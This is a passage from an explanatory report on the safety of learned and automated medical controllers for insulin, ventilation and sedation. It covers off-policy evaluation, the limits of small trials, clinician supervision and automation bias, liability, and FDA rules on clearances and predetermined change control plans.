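This controller would pass a test plan that introduced one error at a time. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, or 30 million runs on 300 virtual patients, even without faults. Engineers therefore first find which settings and traits affect the result most, then test combinations of those more thoroughly.

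Researchers have used the UVA/Padova simulator to test AndroidAPS, one of the systems that patients built for themselves. They varied insulin sensitivity by 30% in both directions. For the most promising configurations, they also simulated a realistic mistake by making mealtime doses 50% too large or too small. Like hazard analysis, a stress test covers only the dangers that somebody thought of.

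### What past records can't show

For intensive care, researchers often have millions of hours of treatment records but no simulator that regulators accept. They use the records to estimate how patients would have done under a new policy, a method called off-policy evaluation. This is difficult because the records only show how patients did under the treatment their doctors chose.

One method keeps the patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, and gives each a weight

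$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action and $b$ is the probability that doctors would. Suppose the policy always makes a definite choice and doctors agree with it half the time. After ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 has received the policy's treatment throughout. In a data set of 11,585 patients, that leaves about 11. One more death among them would raise the policy's estimated death rate by nine percentage points. If doctors make a decision every two hours, all of this happens within the first day.

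Fitted Q-evaluation discards fewer patients. It works backwards through the records and estimates the value of each action as the immediate reward plus the value of what the policy would do next. If doctors rarely did what the policy would do next, that value is a guess, and it affects the estimates for all the earlier steps.

*Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2025) describes these estimates as often unstable or hard for clinicians to interpret. Its alternative predicts a patient's next state by averaging what happened to similar patients on similar ventilator settings. Doctors can then inspect the predicted course of treatment, including how much blood oxygen rises and how often the policy uses aggressive settings. A predicted course is easier to criticise than a single score, but the method still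 fails where no similar patient received the setting, or where the records leave out the doctor's reason for choosing it.

### A ventilation policy on 98 digital twins

*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an estimate from records can differ from the results of a simulation. The researchers trained a policy called T-CQL on the records of 11,585 patients. It chooses five ventilator settings and learns to avoid actions that are missing from the records, especially when its estimates are uncertain. They scored it by fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from records, then tested it on 98 simulated patients with respiratory failure, called "digital twins". They drew the twins' traits from a range calibrated on patients at a hospital in Aachen, rather than copying particular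 people.

A twin had to have a blood oxygen level of at least 60 mmHg, a blood carbon dioxide level of at most 60 mmHg and a peak airway pressure of at most 35 cmH2O. The table compares T-CQL with clinicians' recorded practice and two earlier methods, including DeepVent, whose developers reported that it outperformed doctors.

| Policy | Estimated value from records | Met all limits on the twins |
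|---|---|---|
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |

DeepVent did much better than clinicians in estimates from the records, but on the twins it met the limits less often than they did. Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that off-policy estimates are unreliable, but the two columns also measure different things. The estimated value rises with survival, lower illness scores and lower driving pressure, and doesn't directly include the limits on blood gases or peak pressure. A policy could therefore have an accurate high estimate and still break those limits.

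The study offers only weak evidence that T-CQL is safer than clinicians. The paper describes the percentages as the share of times that all the limits were met, but each one matches a whole number of twins out of 98. T-CQL therefore seems to have met all the limits for 47 twins and clinicians for 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. T-CQL also missed at least one limit in more than half of cases, so the title's "ensuring safety" is too strong. Some twins may have been so ill that no settings would have met all three limits. Searching for the best possible settings for each twin would separate those cases from the policy's failures.

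The study's design is still better than testing a policy only on records or only in the simulator that trained it. The policy learned from American hospital records, and the twins came from a separate model of the heart and lungs, calibrated on German patients.

### Learned controllers in patients

The University of Virginia's neural-network artificial pancreas is the clearest case of a learned controller that dosed patients directly. Rodrigues and colleagues report that it was trained on about 4.5 million simulated days of the predictive controller it copies. In the hotel trial described earlier, the 15 adults used both controllers in random order, for a total of 12.5 patient-days on the network. According to the trial database MedPath, staff supervised the sessions and the participants already used Control-IQ at home.

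UVA Health reported that time in range was almost the same with both. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. The researchers also ran both algorithms in the background on identical inputs, and their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. This comparison is better evidence that the network matches the original than the patients' glucose is, because glucose also depends on meals and chance. But the comparison can't show that the original controller's limits were right.

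The later AIDANET trial had less direct supervision. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports that the six participants used the system in their everyday lives. Rodrigues and colleagues add that staff monitored them remotely. Participants' glucose was in range 68% of the time without meal announcements.

A network can also control just one part of the dosing. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a network that detects meals and gives insulin for them. It detected 83% of meals, after an average of 26 minutes. About one detection in six was false. Insulin for a meal nobody has eaten can directly cause low glucose, so this design needs a firm cap on each automatic meal dose.

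The largest of these trials took place in three Shanghai hospitals. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to five days of doses from either a system called iNCDSS or senior specialists. An earlier paper by the same team, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a learned dosing system in stages. The system's doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 0.95 for senior doctors and 1.46 for junior ones. The team then ran the 16-patient feasibility trial.

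In the Shanghai trial, time in range was 76.4% with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the specialists. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a result up to 6 percentage points worse than the specialists'. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the system passed. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose.

Doctors reviewed every recommendation, however, and adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%). The other eight matter more for safety than the agreement rate, because an unsupervised system would have given those doses. The trial therefore supports iNCDSS as an adviser to doctors but provides little evidence of how it would perform alone. The trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections or surgery during their stay, so it didn't test the dosing limits on them.

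### Did the trial reach the limits?

A patient trial tests a limit only if the controller reaches it. In 20 calm hours at a hotel, a cap on insulin may never take effect, in which case the trial would have gone equally well with a cap twice as high. Few of these trials report how often the limits took effect. One exception is the trial of PEPPER, an adaptive dose calculator that participants used for 12 weeks. Rodrigues and colleagues report that safety limits restricted 5% of its recommendations for the typical participant. Time in range wasn't significantly better than with an ordinary calculator, and the trial ended early because the device was discontinued.

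They also describe a trial in which a neural network forecast low glucose and suspended insulin, so the safety layer itself was learned. Both groups had the same layer, so the trial couldn't measure the layer's effect. Over 76 hours, glucose was below 70 mg/dL about 1% of the time in each group.

### What zero events can exclude

If nobody in a trial has a severe event, the true risk could still be well above zero. Suppose each patient has a probability $p$ of a severe event during the trial. The chance that none of $n$ patients has one is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

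$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the 75 patients in the iNCDSS group, $3/n$ is 4%, so the trial can't exclude a severe low in one patient in 25 over five days. Dividing 3 by the total time at risk instead gives a yearly rate, which allows a comparison with the Control-IQ trial described earlier:

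| Trial | People on the system | Time each | Severe lows per person per year that the trial can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia neural network | 15 | 20 hours | 88 |
| iNCDSS | 75 | 5 days | 2.9 |
| Control-IQ | 112 | 6 months | 0.05 |

None of the three trials had a severe low, but they differ greatly in how reassuring they are. The neural network was tested for only 12.5 patient-days, so the absence of severe lows is almost no evidence that they are rare. Nobody thinks it causes 88 severe lows a year, because it closely matches a tested controller and its users spent little time below 70 mg/dL. Marketed systems have had much larger trials. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of Control-IQ+ with 319 patients, two-thirds of whom used the device for 13 weeks. That is about 1,500 times as many patient-days as the neural network had.

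The calculation assumes that patients in the trial face the same risks as later users. But a trial can understate those risks if a doctor blocks a bad dose or a nurse offers juice in time to prevent a severe event. Simulated days can't replace real patients. If the 4.5 million days of training had contained no severe lows, the formula would give a tiny upper limit on risk, but only for the simulated patients. To exclude a risk of one in 1,000 for real patients, a trial needs about 3,000 patients with no severe events. If one patient has an event, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

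## Can a clinician or patient be the last safeguard?

Under most operating envelopes, a controller that reaches the limit hands control to a person. Outside the envelope, the controller has no tested dosing rule and often can't identify what went wrong. An insulin pump stuck at its maximum dose can't distinguish a leak from an infection, so a person has to check. A person can also do things the device can't, such as replacing a tube, giving sugar or choosing another drug.

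### Time, information and skill

A handover protects the patient only if the person can complete it before harm occurs:

$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$

FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether the user has the training and the access to the controls needed to respond in time. Suppose a nurse is caring for three ventilated patients when a software fault ends automatic control on all three machines. If the nurse needs two minutes for each machine, the third patient waits four minutes before the nurse starts on theirs. A test with one nurse and one ventilator would not show this delay.

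When a drug controller loses its sensor, the FDA wants the display to show the person recent vital signs, the reason for the change of mode and how to fix the problem, along with past doses. The reason affects what the person should do next. If the sensor came loose, the last dose may still be right, but if the controller had reached its maximum dose, the patient is probably getting worse.

Skill is harder to supply at the moment of handover than time or information. A nurse who hasn't adjusted an infusion by hand for a year may have both and still choose the wrong rate.

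### When stopping is safe

Until someone takes over, the fallback mode has to protect the patient. The right fallback depends on what happens without the treatment and how soon help will come. The response times in this table are rough estimates.

| Situation | Who responds | How soon | Reasonable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump, user asleep at home | The user or a relative, if the alarm wakes them | Perhaps not until morning | A short pause if glucose was low, then a cautious background rate |
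| Propofol for general anaesthesia | An anaesthetist in the room | Within a minute | Continue at a preset rate |
| Propofol for light sedation | A staff member watching the patient | Within a minute | Stop the drug |
| Ventilator in intensive care | A nurse with several patients | Several minutes | Keep ventilating at a setting known to be adequate |

The two uses of propofol in the table need opposite fallbacks. Under light sedation, with no ventilator, the main danger is too much propofol, and stopping the drug lets the patient wake up. During surgery, waking up is a danger, particularly if another drug has paralysed the patient, who then can't signal that they are awake. Continuing propofol at a preset rate is acceptable during surgery because an anaesthetist can correct it almost at once. The dedicated team member that FDA required for SEDASYS also kept the response time short.

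A ventilator can't stop at all if the patient can't breathe unaided. The nurse may be with another patient, so the ventilator has to run safely without new clinical decisions for longer than an anaesthesia pump does.

The sleeping insulin user is the hardest case because neither stopping nor continuing insulin is safe all night. Suppose the sensor fails at midnight with glucose at 120 mg/dL, and the pump returns to a background rate 0.2 units an hour above what the person needs that night. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, glucose falls by roughly 10 mg/dL an hour, reaching 70 at 5 a.m. and 40 at 8 a.m. Delivering no insulin would prevent this but could lead to ketoacidosis. Omnipod 5 uses the lower of two background rates, which is a sensible compromise, though both could be too high on a given night. Low glucose also causes confusion and eventually unconsciousness, so the user may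 be unable to respond to it.

### What automation does to the people watching it

People who used to adjust a treatment themselves become observers when a controller takes over, and FDA names four problems that can follow.

Automation bias is the tendency to believe information from automated technology without checking it. For example, a nurse might give insulin because the display shows high glucose, even though the patient is sweating and confused, which are signs of low glucose. Complacency means monitoring the technology less often or less carefully because it seems unlikely to be wrong. Loss of situational awareness means knowing less about the state of the patient or the device because the device has been making and carrying out the decisions. Skill degradation is the gradual loss of the ability to make and carry out those decisions without the device.

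A more reliable controller can make all four worse. Staff stay alert and get regular practice when a controller fails every week, but if it fails once every two years, the nurse on duty may never have seen a failure.

FDA suggests that trainees experience failures of the automation and its alarms during practice. If the instructions rely on users to recognise a developing danger and intervene, FDA also wants test results showing that they can. Simulations may not be enough, because some user errors appear only in real use. FDA therefore recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when a device enters a fallback mode.

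### A normal reading can hide a sick patient

Even an attentive nurse gets less warning when a controller holds a failing patient's blood pressure steady. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally. Without treatment, their blood pressure would be 65 mmHg now and would fall by 5 mmHg every hour. Each unit of a drug raises it by 5 mmHg, and the maximum dose is 6 units. The controller's target is 75 mmHg, and the alarm sounds at 65 mmHg.

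| Hours | Pressure without the drug | Pressure on a fixed 2 units | Automatic dose | Pressure with automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 75 | 2 | 75 |
| 2 | 55 | 65 (alarm) | 4 | 75 |
| 4 | 45 | 55 | 6 (maximum) | 75 |
| 6 | 35 | 45 | 6 | 65 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds after two hours with a fixed dose but after six with automatic control, when the patient is much sicker and the controller has no more drug to give. If the syringe then runs out, the pressure drops towards 35.

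The controller helped this patient by keeping the blood pressure up for hours in which someone could have found the bleeding, but nobody had a reason to look. A second alarm, set to sound when the dose reaches 4 units, would go off after two hours. That is as early as the warning with the fixed dose, and the patient would still have normal blood pressure.

### Do physicians stop unsafe advice?

Researchers at Imperial College London tested this in a simulated intensive care ward. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that 38 physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. They then saw advice that they believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had written, and chose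 again. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The physicians also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically, which is the question closest to supervising a controller. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. Without senior help, about 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead, and about six would have gone ahead even if every request for help had led to a rejection. On a real ward, the senior doctor might arrive too late.

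Junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe advice at similar rates (79% and 83%), but juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% compared with 28%). In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse followed a script to argue for the AI's advice. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had decided to stop the advice but then changed their minds.

Stopping safe advice isn't necessarily a mistake, since the physicians' own doses varied widely. But it becomes a problem when unsafe advice is rare. In the study, a third of the advice was unsafe. If only 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as in the study, they would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Because 97% of their interventions would be on safe advice, they would probably start to intervene less and miss more of the unsafe doses.

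Nineteen of the 38 physicians provided usable eye-tracking data. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look back more at the chart, monitor or patient. They had studied these before the advice appeared, so not looking back may have been reasonable. The screen showed four kinds of explanation for the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 94 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on explanations of unsafe advice and 75 on explanations of safe advice. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. The physicians rated the explanations as useful overall, but their ratings of each kind didn't match how much they looked at it.

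### Why real supervision may be worse

The simulation favoured the physicians in several ways. They had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, and the unsafe doses were extreme. They also chose their own dose first, which gave them something to compare with the advice. A nurse watching an automatic pump doesn't normally choose a dose first. The physicians with eye-tracking data averaged 5.4 minutes per patient. An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day, so reviewing them all at that pace would take 26 hours.

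In other experiments, clinicians supervised much less effectively. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

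*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations, although they reported less trust in them. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any quality. The results depend on the task and the people, so a manufacturer can't use the 83% from the sepsis study in the risk analysis for a different device.

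### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

If people often can't check a machine's decisions, it may be unfair to blame them for its mistakes. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare a clinician who takes the blame for an AI's mistakes to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Yan Jia, who noticed the missing safety rule in the AI Clinician, is a co-author.

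Lawton and colleagues argue that a clinician who sees a recommendation without understanding how the software reached it can only accept it or fall back on their own judgement. If the patient is harmed, the clinician is also the easiest person to sue. A claim against the developer has to prove that the product was defective, which is difficult and expensive when the software is opaque. A claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer can usually afford to pay. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a Tesla driver. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, yet in the UK the driver would probably be liable.

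Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) adds that doctors may face a claim for rejecting good advice as well as for following bad advice. The organisation helps doctors who face negligence claims, so it has an interest in shifting liability to developers. In its hypothetical example, a family doctor follows software advice to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient then has a serious bleed. This example is fairly weak support for the argument, because the doctor could have checked the dose against the patient's blood tests and recent illness. The argument is stronger for a nurse who has two minutes to take over from a controller that has been making decisions all night.

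*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters whom the patient sues, even if the employer pays, because a lawsuit still harms the clinician personally and professionally, and developers who are never liable have little incentive to fix faults.

Another objection is that supervision sometimes works. The sepsis physicians stopped about five in six unsafe recommendations, and doctors in the Shanghai insulin trial declined eight of the system's doses. This is a good reason to keep clinicians involved, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible for the errors they miss. Lawton and colleagues also want to keep the clinician, but would prefer software that predicts the result of each treatment and leaves the choice to the clinician and patient. That could work for a decision about starting insulin, but not for a pump that has to choose a dose every five minutes.

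Blame also affects whether people use the technology at all. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports simulated consultations between doctors and actors playing patients. Both groups expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened, and the paper warns that clinicians may turn such tools off. Members of the UK's National AI Commission also agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption.

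The law is changing faster in the European Union than in Great Britain. Under a directive that member states must adopt by December 2026, software counts as a product, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. British law dates from 1987 and doesn't seem to cover software sold on its own. That gap matters less for a pump or ventilator sold with its controller built in. But British courts assess whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so a fault introduced by a later software update may not count.

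## What do regulators approve, and what happens when the controller changes?

The manufacturer usually proposes a controller's operating limits, and the regulator decides whether the evidence supports selling the device for a stated use. In the clearest American example, the FDA authorised the insulin controller Control-IQ in December 2019 and also wrote requirements that every later insulin controller of the same kind has to meet.

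### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, and class III has the strictest requirements. By law, any new kind of device starts in class III, regardless of its risk, and needs premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer must show with its own evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. SEDASYS and Medtronic's MiniMed 670G both took this route. In 2016, the 670G became the first hybrid closed-loop insulin system approved in the United States.

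A 510(k), named after a section of the law, is quicker. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.

De Novo classification is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but doesn't need the full approval process. FDA puts the device in class I or II, and it can then be a predicate for others. For a class II device, FDA can add special controls, which are requirements for that type of device beyond the general rules for all devices.

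Tandem filed a De Novo request for Control-IQ on 15 July 2019, and FDA granted it on 13 December. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote the decision into federal regulations. It defines the new class as devices that calculate drug doses from glucose and other inputs, then command a connected pump to deliver them. "Interoperable" means the controller can work with sensors and pumps from other companies.

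In August 2025, FDA cleared Medtronic's SmartGuard algorithm under the new class, with Control-IQ as the predicate, after a 130-day review, as Innolitics reports. SmartGuard uses PID control and Control-IQ uses model predictive control, so devices can be "equivalent" even if their algorithms differ. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make it less safe or effective. A neural network that doses insulin could probably use this route too, since the definition of the class doesn't specify how the software calculates the dose.

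The main SmartGuard study enrolled 222 people at 25 American sites. The share of time adults spent with glucose above 180 mg/dL fell from 32% before the study period to 18%, and children's fell from 44% to 27%. These are large improvements, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether SmartGuard is better or worse than Control-IQ.

### The special controls

The table lists the main special controls for insulin controllers and the decisions they leave open.

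| Subject | What the manufacturer must provide | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | Results that represent the intended patients and realistic use | The trial's size and length, and what result is good enough |
| Human factors | A study showing that intended users can operate the device safely | How many users to test, and which mistakes are tolerable |
| Connected devices | Specifications for the sensors and pumps that may connect | Most of the figures in those specifications |
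| Lost communication | Proof that treatment stays safe during and after an interruption | How long dosing may continue, and at what rate |
| Hazard tracing | An analysis linking every hazard to a tested safeguard | Which hazards to list, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Event logs | Records of commands, faults, alarms and connections | How long to keep them, beyond "an adequate period" |

The clinical data must cover each insulin the controller will use, unless the manufacturer can justify leaving one out. A faster insulin changes how much of a dose is still active an hour later. For the iLet, the manufacturer supplied a 13-week study of Fiasp, a fast-acting insulin, in 46 children and adolescents. Innolitics reports that their time in range rose by 12 percentage points from baseline and their time below 54 mg/dL fell slightly. These results are reassuring about everyday control, but a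 study of 46 people with no comparison group is weak evidence about rare severe lows.

The label must warn against use in children unless data or other information show that it is safe. The range of approved patients for Control-IQ grew as evidence arrived. FDA first authorised it for people aged 14 and over. By February 2025, its successor, Control-IQ+, was cleared for people with type 1 diabetes from age 2 and for adults with type 2, according to Innolitics.

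The rule on connected devices protects the controller from poor equipment. The controller may take glucose readings only from a class of monitors that FDA has cleared for this purpose, and may command only a matching class of pumps, unless FDA accepts an alternative. The controller's manufacturer and the makers of those devices must also agree on who will handle complaints, report injuries and investigate faults.

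When communication is lost, a controller may be unable to determine whether a dose was delivered. Suppose it orders 2 units of insulin and the connection drops before the pump confirms delivery. If the controller repeats the order and the first dose did go through, the patient gets 4 units. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra 2 units lower glucose by a further 100 mg/dL. It is safer to count the first dose as delivered until the pump's records show otherwise. The rule doesn't prescribe that solution, but it requires tests of events that occur during an interruption, and a log of both the command and the confirmation.

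Hazard tracing links each hazard found in the risk analysis to a safeguard in the finished product. For a sensor that reads too high overnight, the manufacturer would list the hazard, the cap or alarm that addresses it, and the test showing that it works. Reviewers can then spot a hazard with no safeguard or a safeguard nobody tested.

The remaining controls cover training and labelling. The label must state how often severe low glucose and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study and list any group for whom the device is unsafe.

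### A rule without a dose limit

None of these controls sets a glucose threshold or a maximum dose. FDA uses the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" ten times in the requirements, on matters including clinical performance, connected devices and training. Tandem therefore proposed the stops, caps and timers in Control-IQ, and FDA judged them and the supporting evidence acceptable.

FDA had good reason not to write Control-IQ's limits into the rule in 2019, because a sensible limit depends on the rest of the design. Such a rule might have required every controller to return to the user's programmed rates when the sensor fails. The iLet has no programmed rates, so it could not have met that requirement. A fixed dose cap would also be too high for a small child or too low for an adult with severe insulin resistance.

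But FDA does set numerical requirements when it thinks they suit every device in a class. Its separate rule for the glucose monitors that feed these controllers has many. For example, when a monitor reads below 70 mg/dL, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings are within 15 mg/dL of the true value. No monitor in the study may read below 70 mg/dL when true glucose is above 180 mg/dL. A common standard is easier to write for monitors because they all measure the same thing. Controllers differ more, but some outcomes, such as time below 54 mg/dL, mean the same for all of them. FDA could set a maximum for that time without dictating how a controller stays under it.

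The flexible rule also makes it hard for outsiders to check the envelope. FDA (2026) published Medtronic's summary with its January 2026 clearance of SmartGuard. The summary's description of the algorithm mentions "several layers" of safeguards against giving too much or too little insulin but doesn't explain what they are. A doctor comparing two pumps can find their glucose targets but may not find what makes each one stop dosing. A new manufacturer can't easily tell how much evidence was enough last time, although it can ask FDA in a meeting before applying.

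Publishing the limits, as OpenAPS did, would solve much of this without making them uniform. Manufacturers who worry that competitors will copy them have a stronger case for keeping the dosing algorithm secret than for keeping secret the point at which it must stop.

### What the guidance and the standard add

The 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices covers all three routes, but it doesn't determine which route a device needs. Its recommendations aren't binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach that meets the law. FDA recommends a fuller description of the device than the insulin rule requires, including every automatic and fallback mode, the range and step size of every setting that users can change, and whether the device chooses its own treatment target. If the controller uses a pump or sensor already on the market, FDA also recommends checking that component's record of recalls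 and injury reports. A sensor may need to be more accurate to control a pump than to give readings to a nurse.

The guidance relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop medical controllers, for the engineering details. FDA recommends following the standard or an equivalent method. The standard covers the controller's response, disturbances, fallback modes, alarms, usability and the recording of variables.

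The response specifications are the most relevant to the envelope. Suppose a blood pressure controller has to raise a patient's pressure from 60 to 75 mmHg. The pressure climbs to 79, an overshoot of 4 mmHg, then settles at 76, leaving a steady-state deviation of 1 mmHg. The settling time is eight minutes. The manufacturer specifies acceptable values for such quantities in advance and tests the device against them under normal and worst-case conditions. It must then show that meeting those values keeps patients safe.

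FDA also recommends logging mode changes, user inputs and the number of times clinicians intervened. The intervention counts are particularly useful. If nurses override a controller far more often on one ward than on another, the patients or working conditions there may differ from what its designers assumed.

Although the guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, it asks manufacturers of learned controllers to describe the model's architecture, how they trained it, where the data came from and how they divided the data between training and testing. They should also explain how the people in the data represent the intended patients. For a network trained on simulated days, this means explaining how the simulator represents those patients. A description of the architecture helps with repeating the tests, but it can't show which doses the network will choose for an unusual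 patient.

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risk and monitor them once on sale. One proposal is to rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports using both ratings. An automatic insulin pump would rate highly on both, although today's pumps don't use generative AI.

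### Adapting to a patient and changing the algorithm

SmartGuard adapts continually to each user, yet Medtronic doesn't need FDA's permission each time it does so. The reason is that FDA reviewed the method of adaptation along with the device. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters that the controller uses for one patient on day $t$. An adaptive controller updates them by a fixed procedure:

$\theta_{t+1} = g(\theta_t,\ \text{new data}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} \in \Theta$

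and calculates each dose as $f(\text{state}, \theta_t)$. FDA's review covers the dosing rule $f$, the update procedure $g$ and the allowed range $\Theta$. Parameters can change inside that range without changing the approved design. If Medtronic rewrites $f$ or $g$, or widens $\Theta$, it has changed the device.

Before it starts, SmartGuard also needs five consecutive hours of insulin delivery history, at least two days of total daily doses, and valid readings from both the sensor and a blood test. Once running, it adjusts insulin every five minutes, but its list of targets and its permitted range of daily insulin stay the same for everyone.

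This division works well when $\theta$ contains a few quantities that engineers can interpret, such as a person's daily insulin need. It works less well for a neural network that retrains itself on each patient. Its parameters might be a million weights, and engineers can't predict the size of the next dose from a limit on each weight, so the approved bounds would have to apply to the dose itself.

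Manufacturers need a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness normally needs a supplement to the approval. Medtronic's recent filings show where the boundary falls:

| Change | Did it need a new clearance? |
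|---|---|
| SmartGuard adjusts its parameters for one user | No, this is part of the cleared design |
| A clinician changes the insulin duration from 4 to 3 hours | No, both are within the cleared range |
| Medtronic adds adults with type 2 diabetes | Yes, cleared in January 2026 |
| Medtronic adds the insulins Fiasp and Lyumjev | Yes |
| Medtronic adds the use of other digitally connected devices | Yes, cleared in February 2026 |

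The last two rows come from FDA (2026), the record of the February clearance, which also lists the daily dose range, insulin duration and glucose targets as unchanged. The controller can therefore need a new review even when its numerical limits stay the same. Control-IQ+ is a clearer example because its clearance for pregnancy involved no software changes. A limit that is safe for one group of patients may not be safe for another, so changing the patient group also changes the envelope.

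### Changes approved in advance

Repeated reviews don't suit software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the regulator approve certain future changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, though FDA had already accepted some, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

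FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published similar principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026). Its example of a suitable change is updating a model with newer data so that it covers more of an existing patient population, provided that the intended use stays the same.

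Here is how a plan might work for a hypothetical insulin controller whose learned component forecasts glucose:

- **The change:** once a year, the manufacturer may retrain the forecaster on new records. The inputs, the targets, the dose caps and the permitted patients stay the same.
- **The test:** the new version must forecast at least as accurately as the old one for children, adolescents and adults separately, using records from clinics that supplied no training data. In simulation, no age group may spend more than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL.
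- **The release:** the manufacturer gives the update to 500 volunteers for a month, then to everyone if their results meet the same limit. It tells users what has changed.
- **The effects:** better forecasts may lead the controller to give more insulin after meals, so the manufacturer must check for lows in the following four hours.

If the new version fails in adolescents, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan, even if average performance across all users has improved. The manufacturer needs a new submission to raise the dose cap or extend use to pregnant women, because the plan doesn't cover those changes.

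The plan can allow software to install changes automatically, and the changes can differ between hospitals or patients. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, FDA calls automatic changes to a model "continuous learning". Testing each patient's version separately would be difficult. A person who spends 1% of a month below 54 mg/dL spends about seven hours there, perhaps in only a handful of episodes, which is too little data to tell whether a personalised update has made severe lows more common. Automatic updates for individuals therefore need fixed dose limits as well as a statistical test.

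Small losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to increase time below 70 mg/dL by up to 0.3 percentage points over the previous version, nine updates could take a controller from 1.5% to 4.2%, above the international panel's limit of 4%. Comparing every update with the originally authorised version would prevent this. Similarly, American law already requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

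IMDRF expects the acceptance criteria to be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and expects the plan to block any change that fails to meet them. A manufacturer will usually need another authorisation to revise the plan. Otherwise, it could make a failed update pass by loosening the criteria.

Both of Medtronic's 2026 clearances include a change control plan. FDA explains in its letters that changes consistent with the plan need no new notification, but that a significant departure requires one, and selling the changed device without it would break the law. Such plans already apply to marketed insulin controllers, although SmartGuard is adaptive rather than learned.

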